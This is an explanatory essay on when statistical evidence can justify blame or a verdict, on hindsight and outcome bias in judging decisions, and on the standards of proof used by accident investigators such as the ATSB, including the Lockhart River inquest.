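A test can separate witnesses from headcounts, but we also need a reason to prefer witnesses. Thomson's reason is that a jury should not be right by luck. A jury that convicts because a coin landed heads acts unjustly even if the defendant is guilty. She thinks a less obvious case is similar. Two men, Tice and Simonson, independently try to kill a hunter. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the hunter. If a jury convicts Tice of murder because there is a 95 per cent probability that he fired that pellet, and he did fire it, the jury is right by luck.

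Thomson thinks a civil jury should find it more likely than not that some fact in evidence guarantees the defendant's liability, and a criminal jury should be sure of this beyond reasonable doubt. Neither standard requires certainty. It is still odd to call a verdict lucky when it had a 95 per cent chance of being right, especially if a verdict based on a 70 per cent reliable witness does not count as lucky. Her argument will mostly persuade people who already think that the causal connection matters.

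Lara Buchak (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, starts instead from how people blame one another. She distinguishes belief, which is all or nothing, from credence, a degree of confidence. In her example, someone leaves a phone in a room with Jake and Barbara and returns to find it stolen. Suppose men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner should be about 91 per cent confident that Jake took it and, if only money were at stake, should bet on it. But Jake could fairly object that the owner has no evidence about him in particular. If men and women were equally likely to steal and a 90 per cent reliable witness had seen Jake take the phone, the owner could believe that he took it, despite being slightly less confident.

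Buchak thinks that blame depends on belief. People withhold blame until they have made up their minds about whether someone did the act, and then blame in proportion to how bad it was. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a teenager stole a chocolate bar, and believes it, feels mildly indignant. Someone who thinks it 20 per cent likely that another person robbed a hungry orphan withholds blame, rather than feeling a fifth of the indignation that the robbery would deserve. By contrast, people deciding whether to carry an umbrella weigh the probability of rain against the nuisance of getting wet, without needing to settle whether it will rain.

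The rodeo organisers should therefore be willing to bet at even odds that A did not pay, but should not believe it or blame A. The cold hit is harder to decide on Buchak's account because she gives no general rule for when statistics can support a belief. Her best explanation of the phone case is that stealing the phone could cause a guilty look but could not cause Jake to be a man. Committing a crime could likewise cause a DNA match, which suggests that a match could support belief.

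Another pair of Buchak's examples resembles the difference between repair and blame. A doctor must choose between two drugs, and the better choice depends on whether the patient has a condition that is common in their ethnic group but expensive and painful to test for. The doctor should use the statistic. A police officer knows that drivers from a certain group are more often impaired on one stretch of road. Buchak thinks the officer should not stop more of them, even if doing so would make the road safer, because a stop, unlike a prescription, implies something about the driver's character. The doctor's choice also serves the patient's interests, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the examples show that acting on a statistic about a person is sometimes acceptable if the act does not condemn them.

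The formula for blame from the previous section could count blame based on statistics alone as an extra harm. That would raise the threshold, but the formula would still allow such blame if the probability or the benefit were high enough. Buchak thinks it is never justified, even if 99.9 per cent of a group steal. *Statistical resentment* similarly concludes that learning that 95 per cent of your co-workers badmouth each other never makes it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, although the word of a reliable friend might.

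Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss according to *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, think that a verdict requires knowledge. Civil courts often find against people without knowing that they are liable, since the courts only need to think it more likely than not. Moss can answer this objection because, as Buchak reports, she holds that a degree of confidence can itself amount to knowledge. A court could then know that a defendant is probably liable without knowing that the defendant is liable.

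Moss argues that people who judge a person should remember that he or she may be an exception to the statistics. The rodeo's organisers may know that A probably did not pay, but the headcount cannot rule out that A is one of the 499 who did, so it does not give them the knowledge they need. A cold hit is enough only if the profile is rare enough to dismiss the possibility that somebody else left the sample. This makes the standard partly moral, since it depends on which possibilities a fair judge must take seriously.

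Enoch and colleagues object to all theories of this kind as a basis for law. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. In system A, courts convict only people they know to be guilty, while system B uses less respectable methods but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing A would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, because what matters to an innocent defendant is the chance of conviction. Smith admits that he has not shown why the law should insist on normic support.

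Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence is that it weakens incentives. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and knows that 98 per cent of the crowd will climb the fence. If courts convict on that percentage alone, they will convict him whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If they require a video or a witness, he can greatly reduce his risk of punishment by paying. The same link between conduct and punishment makes evidence sensitive. This link also explains why they would treat DNA differently, since someone planning a crime can hardly count on the police finding a match with an innocent person.

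The incentive argument is the strongest reason for courts to be wary of statistics, because it does not require them to accept more mistakes for the sake of a philosophical ideal. But it depends on the circumstances, as Enoch and colleagues acknowledge. A bus company may respond to liability differently from a man beside a fence, for example by changing drivers' hours. Where statistical evidence would not harm incentives, their argument gives courts no reason to reject it. The argument also has little to do with resenting a colleague, which Buchak explains better. A hospital's finding that a named nurse did wrong is partly a sanction, which affects how other nurses behave, and partly a moral judgment, so both arguments apply.

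### Is probability enough after all?

Some philosophers think that courts should base their verdicts on probabilities. Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism: A Qualified Defence*, argue that legal standards of proof are best understood in terms of probability. Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, calls the concept of knowledge a relic of a bygone age and argues that concern with it distorts how criminal courts use statistics. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues more narrowly that even if statistical evidence is flawed as a basis for belief or knowledge for reasons unrelated to accuracy, it does not automatically follow that courts should treat it as insufficient for legal responsibility.

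The arithmetic supports accepting statistical evidence. At the rodeo where only ten people bought tickets, a court would make ten mistakes by finding against everyone and 990 by finding against nobody. Even if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting everyone does far less harm by this count. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that accurate verdicts have moral as well as practical importance. Anyone who rejects statistical evidence has to explain to victims why testimony from a less reliable witness would have been enough.

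A probabilist can also answer Cohen's complaint that the organisers would collect too much. Buchak mentions the idea that civil courts could divide money in proportion to probability. Each of Cohen's 1,000 spectators would then pay £5.01, and the organisers would recover the £5,010 they are owed. But the 499 people who bought tickets would have to pay again, while the 501 gatecrashers would pay less than the ticket price. This might be a tolerable way to share a loss, as an insurance scheme does, but it would not be a finding that anybody did wrong.

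Probabilists tend to suspect that a bias explains why most people recoil from a verdict against A. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller have both offered psychological explanations. Critics of the ordinary view often cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people neglect base rates, meaning how common something is in the relevant group. People who trust a witness too much and a base rate too little will find the witness more convincing.

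This probably explains some of the reluctance in real courts, where jurors do not know how reliable a witness is, but it does not explain the rodeo case. Cohen gives the probability as 0.501, and his readers accept it but still think that A should win. Thomson makes the same point when she denies that defenders of individual evidence must think such evidence is more likely to be right. A probabilist can still dismiss the reaction as irrational, but has to give a reason other than a mistake about the odds.

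*Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) may bring the two sides closer together. It agrees that standards of proof are thresholds of probability, but argues that courts should derive the probabilities using Thomson's analysis of causes rather than only from statistics. On this view, the headcount alone does not give a court the probability it needs. Whether the causal requirement is part of the probability calculation or separate from it matters to the theory of probability, but either way the organisers need more than a headcount to win against A.

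Blame therefore probably requires both stronger evidence than repair does and a different kind of evidence. A probability threshold is still necessary, because evidence about a particular person can be too weak. Smith himself favours keeping one, noting that a witness's statement can have normic support and yet be doubtful because so many things can distort a memory. A high probability is also not enough for blame when it comes only from facts about a group. The case for requiring more than group facts is strong but less secure than the case for a threshold, and rare DNA profiles may be an exception. The philosopher Ross notes that almost all of those who reject bare statistics do so in both civil and criminal cases, though some exempt evidence with a minuscule chance of error.

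Fixing a system does not have this second requirement, but it does need the right statistics. If a hospital finds that drug errors are more common at night, that does not show that brighter lights would prevent them, because the night staff may be tired.

### When an inquiry has only patterns

Suppose 95 of a hospital's 100 nurses say in an anonymous survey that they skip the barcode scan at night. One of the 100 has given a fatal injection of the wrong drug, and the scanner's log for that night is missing. The survey is ample reason to find out why nurses skip the scan and to make scanning quicker or harder to avoid. But it is not enough to find that this nurse skipped the scan, even though the probability is 95 per cent based on the survey alone.

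The inquiry can publish the survey result as a fact about the hospital, but if it writes that this nurse "very probably" skipped the scan, most readers will take that as an accusation. Smith thinks that someone who tells Joe's family and employer that he is a looter, with only the shop's sales figures as evidence, wrongs him much as a court would by convicting him. A widely read official inquiry could harm a nurse more than a gossip could.

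The inquiry can still use the pattern to decide what to look for. It has good reason to question this nurse, who gave the injection, and to search for a copy of the log. It would have much less reason to single out nurses from a particular agency because that agency's staff make more errors on average. If it did, it would be treating people as suspects because of the group they belong to, like Buchak's police officer. Checking everyone who had access to the drug would be fairer.

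Some patterns are evidence for blaming someone, but usually whoever produced the pattern. Thomson describes a rejected job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and shows that the employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the workforce's composition and the rejection, so she counts the figures as evidence about this employer. Similarly, if a manager told the night staff to stop scanning, that could explain why 95 nurses skipped the scan. The survey would then be some evidence against the manager, although the inquiry should first rule out other explanations, such as broken scanners, and look for the instruction itself. If it finds the instruction, it also has better evidence about the nurse, for the same reason that the drunken party would be evidence against Red Cab.

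An institution that keeps running into this problem can improve its record-keeping. Cohen's organisers had no evidence against A in particular because they had issued no tickets. If they issue tickets at the next rodeo and check them at the seats, fewer people will get in without paying, and the organisers will be able to identify those who do.

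## Is it fair to use hindsight?

Tickets and logs can show what someone did, but people who read them after a failure already know how it ended. Suppose a ward manager put two blue-capped vials of different drugs side by side before anyone had reported a mix-up between them. After a patient dies from such a mix-up, the hospital knows that staff can confuse the vials. It should use this knowledge to rearrange the shelf, but it would be unfair to blame the manager for not having had it.

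The usual rule is to judge a person on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, and to base a repair on everything learned since. Nobody can act on information that does not exist yet, so blaming someone for lacking it doesn't teach anyone to decide better. The hospital chooses a repair now, and it would choose worse if it ignored what it learned from the death.

Both halves of the rule are hard to follow. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which makes them too quick to blame. They can also overestimate how likely it is to happen again, which makes some repairs look more valuable than they are.

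### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on it. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). About 370 students at two Israeli universities read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each event had four possible endings. Some students read only the description, while others also read that a particular ending had happened, though often it had not. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

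Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurka victory, the estimate rose from 21 per cent to 38 per cent among students told that the Gurkas had won. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as likelier when they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an ending also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats.

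In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. The gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, which is close to what a disciplinary panel has to do. They overestimated by 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, did not find the effect and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The evidence for the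 bias therefore comes more from the many later studies, which used other tasks, than from these stories.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is thinking worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when you know exactly how risky it was. To test for it, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave participants all the information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities. In the first of five experiments, 20 American undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those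 seven showed the bias too.

Another experiment used gambles, where no hidden skill could explain the result. A man chose an 80 per cent chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when it ended well and 0.68 when it ended badly, a larger gap than in the original study. Most of them thought that outcomes should count, so the gap partly reflects that view. But the 44 who thought otherwise also rated the decision higher when it ended well.

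Knowing the outcome affects professional reviewers' judgments too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Making the injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by 28. A case summary always leaves things out, so a reviewer might reasonably take a permanent injury as a sign of worse care than the summary describes. This reasoning could justify some of the shift, but it could not explain the results with gambles, where the students knew everything relevant.

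Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students a negligence case. A city could pay $100,000 a year for someone to watch a drawbridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so by the Hand formula the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. One group heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and 24 per cent of them would have hired the operator. A second group heard almost the same evidence as jurors, after a flood, and 57.7 per cent found the city negligent.

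The students decided alone, and the jurors had no instructions about the burden of proof, so a real jury might differ less from a committee. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the committee may have underestimated the risk, rather than the jurors overestimating it. The committee's estimate seems more accurate, however, since the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the bridge. Bigus and Georgiou cite later negligence studies that support the same conclusion.

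### Can reviewers correct for it?

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In a third version of the flood trial, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of other ways events could have gone, but 56 per cent still found the city negligent. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted even though participants knew about it and were told to avoid it. Other researchers urged people to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, also without success. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the techniques that helped made people state reasons why things might have turned out differently, and a judge's reminder doesn't require jurors to do that.

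Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, tested three procedures in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a farmer houses fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She spends the money for this year's flood barriers on new kitchens. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. People who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. The table gives the gap between the two versions in standard deviations, without and with each procedure.

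| Procedure | Gap in blame | Gap in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before learning the outcome | 0.70 to 0.56 | 1.18 to 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which one happened | 0.94 to 0.48 | 1.22 to 0.44 |
| Hear an expert testify that the risk had been 5 per cent | 0.70 to 0.38 | 1.18 to 0.63 |

The gain from estimating the risk first was too small to distinguish from chance. With the other two procedures, the outcome no longer had a detectable effect on how negligent the farmer seemed, although experiments of this size could have missed a small effect. Kneer and Skoczen consider expert testimony the most effective, but real experts usually make their estimates after the accident, when the outcome can influence them as it did the anaesthetists. An estimate written before the failure, such as an old risk assessment, would be much safer.

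Reviewers who do not know the outcome cannot be biased by it. Some scholars have proposed that juries decide on negligence before they hear about the harm, but jurors would guess that there had been an accident. A hospital could hide the outcome more easily by giving outside nurses the records of several night shifts, most of them uneventful, and asking whether anyone had worked carelessly.

### Hindsight and repairs

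Some of what people conclude from an outcome is real learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. After another Gurka victory, the judge should put their chances in the next such war above 50 per cent. Likewise, a death from mixing up two vials is good evidence that the vials are easy to confuse. If the hospital had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they were, and such a death is ten times as likely when vials are easy to confuse as when they are not, the probability should rise to about 53 per cent.

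Hindsight bias could push the hospital's estimate higher. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The same error would raise the hospital's estimate from 53 to 69 per cent. This would not affect its decision about the £50,000 cabinets, which were worth buying at anything above 5 per cent. But if the cabinets cost £600,000, the threshold would be 60 per cent, and the error would lead the hospital to buy them when it shouldn't.

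There is some direct evidence that the bias affects forecasts. In a 1977 study, Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific experiments to people and asked how likely further trials were to repeat the first result. People who had learned the result were more confident that it would recur than people who had only imagined it. Chen and colleagues repeated this study with 608 participants and found a gap of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

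The bias can also hide the need for a repair. If a failure looks obvious in retrospect, people naturally conclude that somebody was careless, and the institution has little reason to question its own methods. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff gives the example of Pearl Harbor. Hindsight led people to blame the American naval commander, Kimmel, for missing warnings among a mass of irrelevant signals, but a new commander would have faced the same mass of signals. Fischhoff calls it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people who err in fallible systems without improving the systems. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) adds that when the past seems unsurprising, people can face many surprises later.

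### What should a losing gambler learn?

Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit research institute, suggested a way to sort useful hindsight from useless hindsight while discussing the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A gambler bets on 32 at roulette, and the wheel stops at 23. The gambler might draw any of these lessons:

- I should have bet on 23.
- I should have seen that the bet was bad on average.
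- I had three chances to see that it was bad: when my partner explained expected value to me, when I felt guilty about sneaking out of the house, and when I suppressed a qualm just before betting.

It is useless for the gambler to wish they had bet on 23, because before the spin it was no more likely than 32. The gambler could have known that the bet was bad, whether or not 32 came up, because each £1 bet on a wheel with 37 numbers that pays 35 to 1 loses about 2.7p on average. But resolving to recognise bad bets in future does not tell the gambler how to do it. Soares prefers the list of missed chances because it identifies moments when the gambler could realistically have acted differently.

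After the death on the ward, it is similarly useless to say that the nurse should have picked up the other vial. It is fairer to say that the nurse should have read the label, if there was enough time and light. It is more useful to learn that a colleague had complained about the blue caps that week, and that the nurse hesitated over the vial but had no one to ask. The hospital could respond to the complaint and have someone on call at night.

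Soares also thinks that many people who look for their own mistakes after a disaster made no important ones. A reasonable step can have a terrible result. People who search their memories for missed chances may also find too many. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen. Months later, when those people believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A nurse who remembers hesitating may never have hesitated, or may hesitate over a dozen vials every night. A complaint written before the death is better evidence than such a memory.

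### When nobody can see the decision

Often, nobody can find out what a person knew or how carefully they acted. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is then fair evidence of a bad decision. Suppose 5 per cent of anaesthetics are given carelessly, and carelessness raises the risk of serious injury from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. About a third of the serious injuries will then follow careless work. An injury is therefore a good reason to investigate an anaesthetist, but much too weak to justify blame. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for dealing with such information in a "scattershot fashion" instead of systematically asking what it shows about the decision.

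Another argument for judging by results is that it gives people an incentive to take care. Suppose a manager can run a plant carefully, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, or carelessly, with a 10 per cent chance, and the owner can see only whether a disaster happens. If the manager loses £100,000 for each disaster, the average loss is £10,000 a year with careless management and £1,000 with careful management. The manager then has a reason to take care as long as the precautions cost him less than £9,000 a year. If the owner accepts any plausible excuse, that reason disappears. It is even worse to praise people for results when they succeed but judge them by their intentions when they fail, because reckless people then get credit for their lucky gambles and are forgiven for the others.

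This is a good argument for tying pay to results, but a much weaker one for blame. If one manager in twenty is careless, about two-thirds of the disasters will still happen to careful managers, and it would be false to say they did wrong. The owner can create the same incentive without accusing anyone by paying a bonus for each safe year. Penalties can also make people too cautious. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that if juries regularly find reasonable precautions inadequate, people will spend more on safety than it is worth. When the owner can observe the manager's decisions, for instance through inspections, it is better to judge those directly.

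### Moral luck

There is also a moral objection to blaming people by results. In an example from Kneer and Skoczen, Frank and Su both drive to work, alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. Under the Control Principle, which Kneer and Skoczen associate with Immanuel Kant, people are morally responsible only for what they can control, so Frank is no more to blame than Su. Yet many philosophers have thought that we blame the unlucky person more, even when we compare the cases directly. This conflict is the problem of moral luck, which Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made famous in the 1970s and 1980s.

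Kneer and Skoczen asked 84 people to judge two farmers who had both gone without flood barriers, only one of whom suffered a flood. More than 60 per cent blamed the farmers equally, but only 49 per cent would have punished them equally. In a similar story about speeding drivers, the figures were 86 and 48 per cent. Kneer and Skoczen conclude that moral luck is not a puzzle, because most people do not blame the unlucky more once they see both cases, and punishment has other purposes, such as deterrence.

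That conclusion is too strong, because a sizeable minority still blamed the unlucky farmer more, and a majority view does not settle what is fair. But the results suggest that most people accept that others should be judged on what they could have known, and break this rule mainly because they see only the case that ended badly. Before the hospital blames the nurse, it could ask what it would do about a colleague who also failed to read the label but happened to pick up the right vial. If it would only give the colleague a reminder, it needs a reason other than the nurse's fault to treat the nurse more harshly.

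## What standard of proof do accident investigators use?

Accident investigators have no common standard of proof. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) asks for a likelihood of about two in three, and applies it separately to each step between a weakness and an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) names a "probable cause", but has sometimes wanted far more certainty than that phrase suggests. In 2008 the ATSB knew of few investigating bodies that clearly stated any standard.

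Air accident investigators do share a rule about blame, which comes from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the document that sets out how countries should investigate air accidents. In the wording the ATSB quoted in 2008, prevention is the "sole objective" of an investigation, and apportioning blame or liability is no part of its purpose. But the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the Annex, told investigators in a 2003 manual not to withhold a cause merely because readers might infer blame from it. ICAO also told them to state a cause outright when they were certain of it, and to add a word such as "probable" when they were only "reasonably sure". It gave little other guidance on how sure they should be.

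### Two ways of sorting what went wrong

The ATSB first looks for safety factors, which are events or conditions that would increase risk if they arose again. It then assesses separately whether each factor contributed to the accident and whether it is a safety issue, meaning a weakness in an organisation or system. The table shows how the bureau sorted some of its findings about the 1999 runway overrun at Bangkok.

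| | Safety issue | Not a safety issue |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributed** | The airline's risk assessment; its procedures and training for landing on wet runways | Several of the crew's actions; heavy rain on the final approach |
| **Did not contribute** | The runway's lack of grooves; cabin crew procedures and training for passing on information in an emergency | The captain's probable moderate fatigue |

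The captain's fatigue could still be a clue to a safety issue, even though it did not contribute to the accident or count as a safety issue itself. If investigators find that a train driver has a medical condition, for example, they have a reason to check how the railway medically examines its drivers.

The bureau ranks safety issues as minor, significant or critical according to the risk they pose to future operations. The rank does not depend on whether an issue contributed to the accident, so a bare runway that did not contribute can deserve more urgent attention than a training problem that did.

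The ATSB gives several reasons for working out what contributed to an accident, even if future risk is what matters. International rules require investigators to determine causes where possible, and coroners and the public expect an explanation. Some organisations will fix a weakness only after someone has shown that it played a part in an accident. The best reason is that a bureau with a limited budget cannot audit a whole airline after every accident, so it works backwards from the accident and looks for weaknesses along the way. It generally stops when it reaches conditions that nobody could realistically change.

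In 2005, Young and three other safety specialists criticised the Bangkok report for giving too little weight to the captain's decision to cancel a go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. They thought this decision was the most critical event in the accident, and that none of the airline's organisational weaknesses had influenced it. The ATSB replied that the cancellation was one of five crew actions that contributed to the accident. It had found nothing to explain the cancellation, but it could trace the other four actions to conditions that might well feature in future accidents.

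The critics have a point if the aim is to explain this overrun, since even the bureau accepts that the cancellation may have been the most unusual of the five actions. If the aim is prevention, the bureau was right to spend more of its report on the other four, because it had found something to fix in them. The bureau refuses to rank contributing factors by importance, partly because many readers would take the ranking as a list of who was most to blame.

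### The most useful findings are the hardest to prove

Investigators are usually most certain about the last events before an accident. A flight recorder may show that a pilot descended too fast, but not that poor training three years earlier was the reason. Yet better training could make thousands of flights safer, many more than correcting one pilot's habits would. In their 2008 paper for the ATSB, Michael Walker and Kym Bills describe this as a dilemma, because the findings that would do most for safety are often the hardest to justify.

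Until 1983, the bureau's predecessor, the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, gave a single cause for each accident. A tribunal criticised it for naming only a pilot's action in a case where other factors had also contributed. It then switched to listing "significant factors", without which the accident would not have happened, but its investigators generally listed a factor only if they were certain or nearly certain of its connection to the accident. As a result, most reports listed technical faults and pilots' actions, and few mentioned weaknesses in organisations.

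The strict standard of proof left pilots as almost the only people in the list, because their actions were the easiest to prove, even though such a standard is supposed to protect people from unfair findings. It also limited what investigators looked for. If they could not show that poor training had contributed, they had little reason to ask why the training was poor. This is the ATSB's own account of its past, and its investigators changed other methods over the same period, so the standard of proof may not explain the whole difference.

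### Judging an accident link by link

The ATSB's answer to the dilemma is to change what investigators have to prove. In its example, a ship runs aground after an error by the first mate, who was tired because of the shift roster. Courts and coroners compare each factor directly with the accident, so they would ask whether the ship would have run aground if the roster had been different. The ATSB calls this the "relative-to-occurrence" approach. It prefers a "link-by-link" approach, which breaks the question into smaller ones:

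- Would the mate probably have been less tired with a different roster?
- Would the mate probably have avoided the error if he had been less tired?
- Would the ship probably have stayed afloat without the error?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, then the error, the fatigue and the roster are all contributing factors, because under the bureau's definition a factor can qualify by contributing to another contributing factor. "Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66 per cent.

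Every link in a causal chain can be probable while the connection between its two ends is improbable. If each link has a probability of 0.67 and the links are independent, the probability that the roster led to the mate's error is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45. The probability that it led to the grounding, across all three links, is about 0.30. The next table shows the probabilities for longer chains and stronger links.

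| Links between the factor and the accident | Each link 67% likely | Each link 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 45% | 81% |
| 3 | 30% | 73% |
| 4 | 20% | 66% |

The bureau's standard is therefore stricter than the balance of probabilities for factors close to the accident, and can be much looser for more distant ones. If the mate's error was 60 per cent likely to have led to the grounding, a civil court could accept the connection but the ATSB could not. If the roster was 30 per cent likely to have led to it, the court would have to reject the connection, but the ATSB could still list the roster as a contributing factor. For a chain of three links to stay above 50 per cent, each link would need to be about 79 per cent likely.

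The bureau acknowledges this, saying that for some remote factors the most anyone can claim is that the accident "may" not have happened without them. It also points out that in many situations each link will be stronger than the minimum. Multiplying the probabilities is only a rough guide. If the evidence for all three links comes from one record of the crew's working hours, the links may all be true or all be false, and the true figure could be closer to 67 per cent than to 30. A factor can also contribute in more than one way. Suppose the roster also left an inexperienced lookout on the bridge, and the chance that this led to the grounding was also 30 per cent. If the two chains were independent, the chance that at least one was real would be 51 per cent.

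Other investigators use different standards of proof for each link. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins asks only that each link be more likely than not, and has traced accidents in several industries to high-level problems in organisations. A chain of three links, each 51 per cent likely, is only 13 per cent likely overall, and Hopkins accepts that such factors are causes "only in a relatively weak sense". Peter Ladkin also assesses each link separately, but he requires near-certainty and has identified few organisational factors. The ATSB chose its figure as a compromise because it feared that a higher standard would produce shallow explanations, and that a lower one would admit factors that many people would consider too weakly connected to the accident.

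Someone deciding whether to change the roster can do so with only a 30 per cent chance that it contributed to the grounding, because the decision depends on how often the roster will exhaust crews in future and what could happen when it does. Interviews with other crews might show almost for certain how often they will be exhausted, even if nobody ever learns why this ship ran aground. But 30 per cent is far too low to blame the manager who wrote the roster for the grounding. A reader who takes "contributing factor" to mean "cause" in the legal sense could easily blame the manager anyway.

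### What counts as enough evidence?

Investigators can seldom calculate these probabilities. The ATSB's current guidance uses percentages to indicate what words such as "probable" mean, but investigators choose the word by judgement. The bureau therefore also needs a standard of evidence, which it applies through a series of tests. Investigators first ask whether a factor existed, for instance whether the mate was tired, and then whether it had an influence. If they cannot show that it did, they ask whether it is still important enough to report.

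According to *Defensible Analysis* (Rosenkrans, 2008), investigators test a factor's influence by considering matters such as its timing and size, whether it has had the same effect before, and what else could explain the result. They set out the evidence for and against each finding in a table. The ATSB now also has its managers review the findings before anyone drafts the analysis, and gives the people and organisations involved between five and 28 working days to comment on a draft.

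General statistics are not enough to pass these tests. Suppose that 51 per cent of failures in one type of engine result from a manufacturing fault. The ATSB would not conclude from this alone that the fault caused the next failure, and would look for evidence that tied it to that engine. The same distinction separates a headcount at a rodeo from a video of somebody climbing the fence. The bureau draws it even though it blames nobody, because explaining a particular accident requires evidence about that accident. The 51 per cent figure would, however, be ample reason to inspect the other engines.

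In 2003, after an inquest into a Whyalla Airlines crash, a South Australian coroner found that the evidence pointed to two independent engine failures. He accused the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) of dismissing this explanation merely because such a coincidence was so unlikely. The ATSB replied that its draft report had described independent failures, and that it changed its mind when new evidence came in. If so, it used the statistics properly, because the rarity of double failures was a good reason to look harder for a common cause, and its conclusion did not have to rest on rarity alone.

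### The dispute over Lockhart River

The ATSB first used this system for a major accident after 7 May 2005, when a small airliner flew into a ridge near Lockhart River in Queensland and killed all 15 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder had not been working, and nobody saw the crash. In its final report, the ATSB (2007) found contributing factors at three levels:

- The captain flew the approach faster and descended more quickly than the company's manual allowed, although he knew that his copilot had no training for that type of approach.
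- The airline, Transair, trained and supervised its pilots poorly, and its chief pilot was also its chief executive and main training pilot.
- The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), which regulates Australian aviation, gave its inspectors inadequate guidance and had weak methods of assessing risk.

The bureau worded the finding about CASA cautiously, writing that with more thorough guidance and risk assessment the accident "may not have occurred". It reasoned that CASA's weaknesses had made it less able to notice Transair's weaknesses, which had affected how the crew flew. If that chain had four links and each only just met the bureau's standard, the probability that CASA was connected to the crash would be about 20 per cent.

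The bureau did not list poor communication between the pilots as a contributing factor. Many experts might have thought it likely, but without a voice recording the bureau did not think it had enough evidence about this particular flight. It reported the possibility separately, along with shortcomings in the design of the navigation chart.

At the inquest, CASA argued that the bureau's threshold of 66 per cent was too low to identify causes reliably, and that the bureau's model of accidents pushed investigators to find fault with organisations such as CASA. In *Inquest into the Aircraft Crash at Lockhart River*, Queensland's State Coroner, Barnes (2007), considered the investigation thorough and rejected the charge of bias. The lead investigator had testified that his team always considered organisational influences but dropped them if the evidence did not support them. Rosenkrans reports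 that an independent government review also found most of the criticism unwarranted. After an aircraft ditched off Norfolk Island in 2009, the bureau was instead criticised for saying too little about the regulator.

Barnes considered it "misconceived" to measure judgements about human behaviour as precisely as 66 per cent implies. He also saw no good reason to require the same certainty for every factor, given that lawyers ask for stronger evidence before making a grave finding (the Briginshaw principle).

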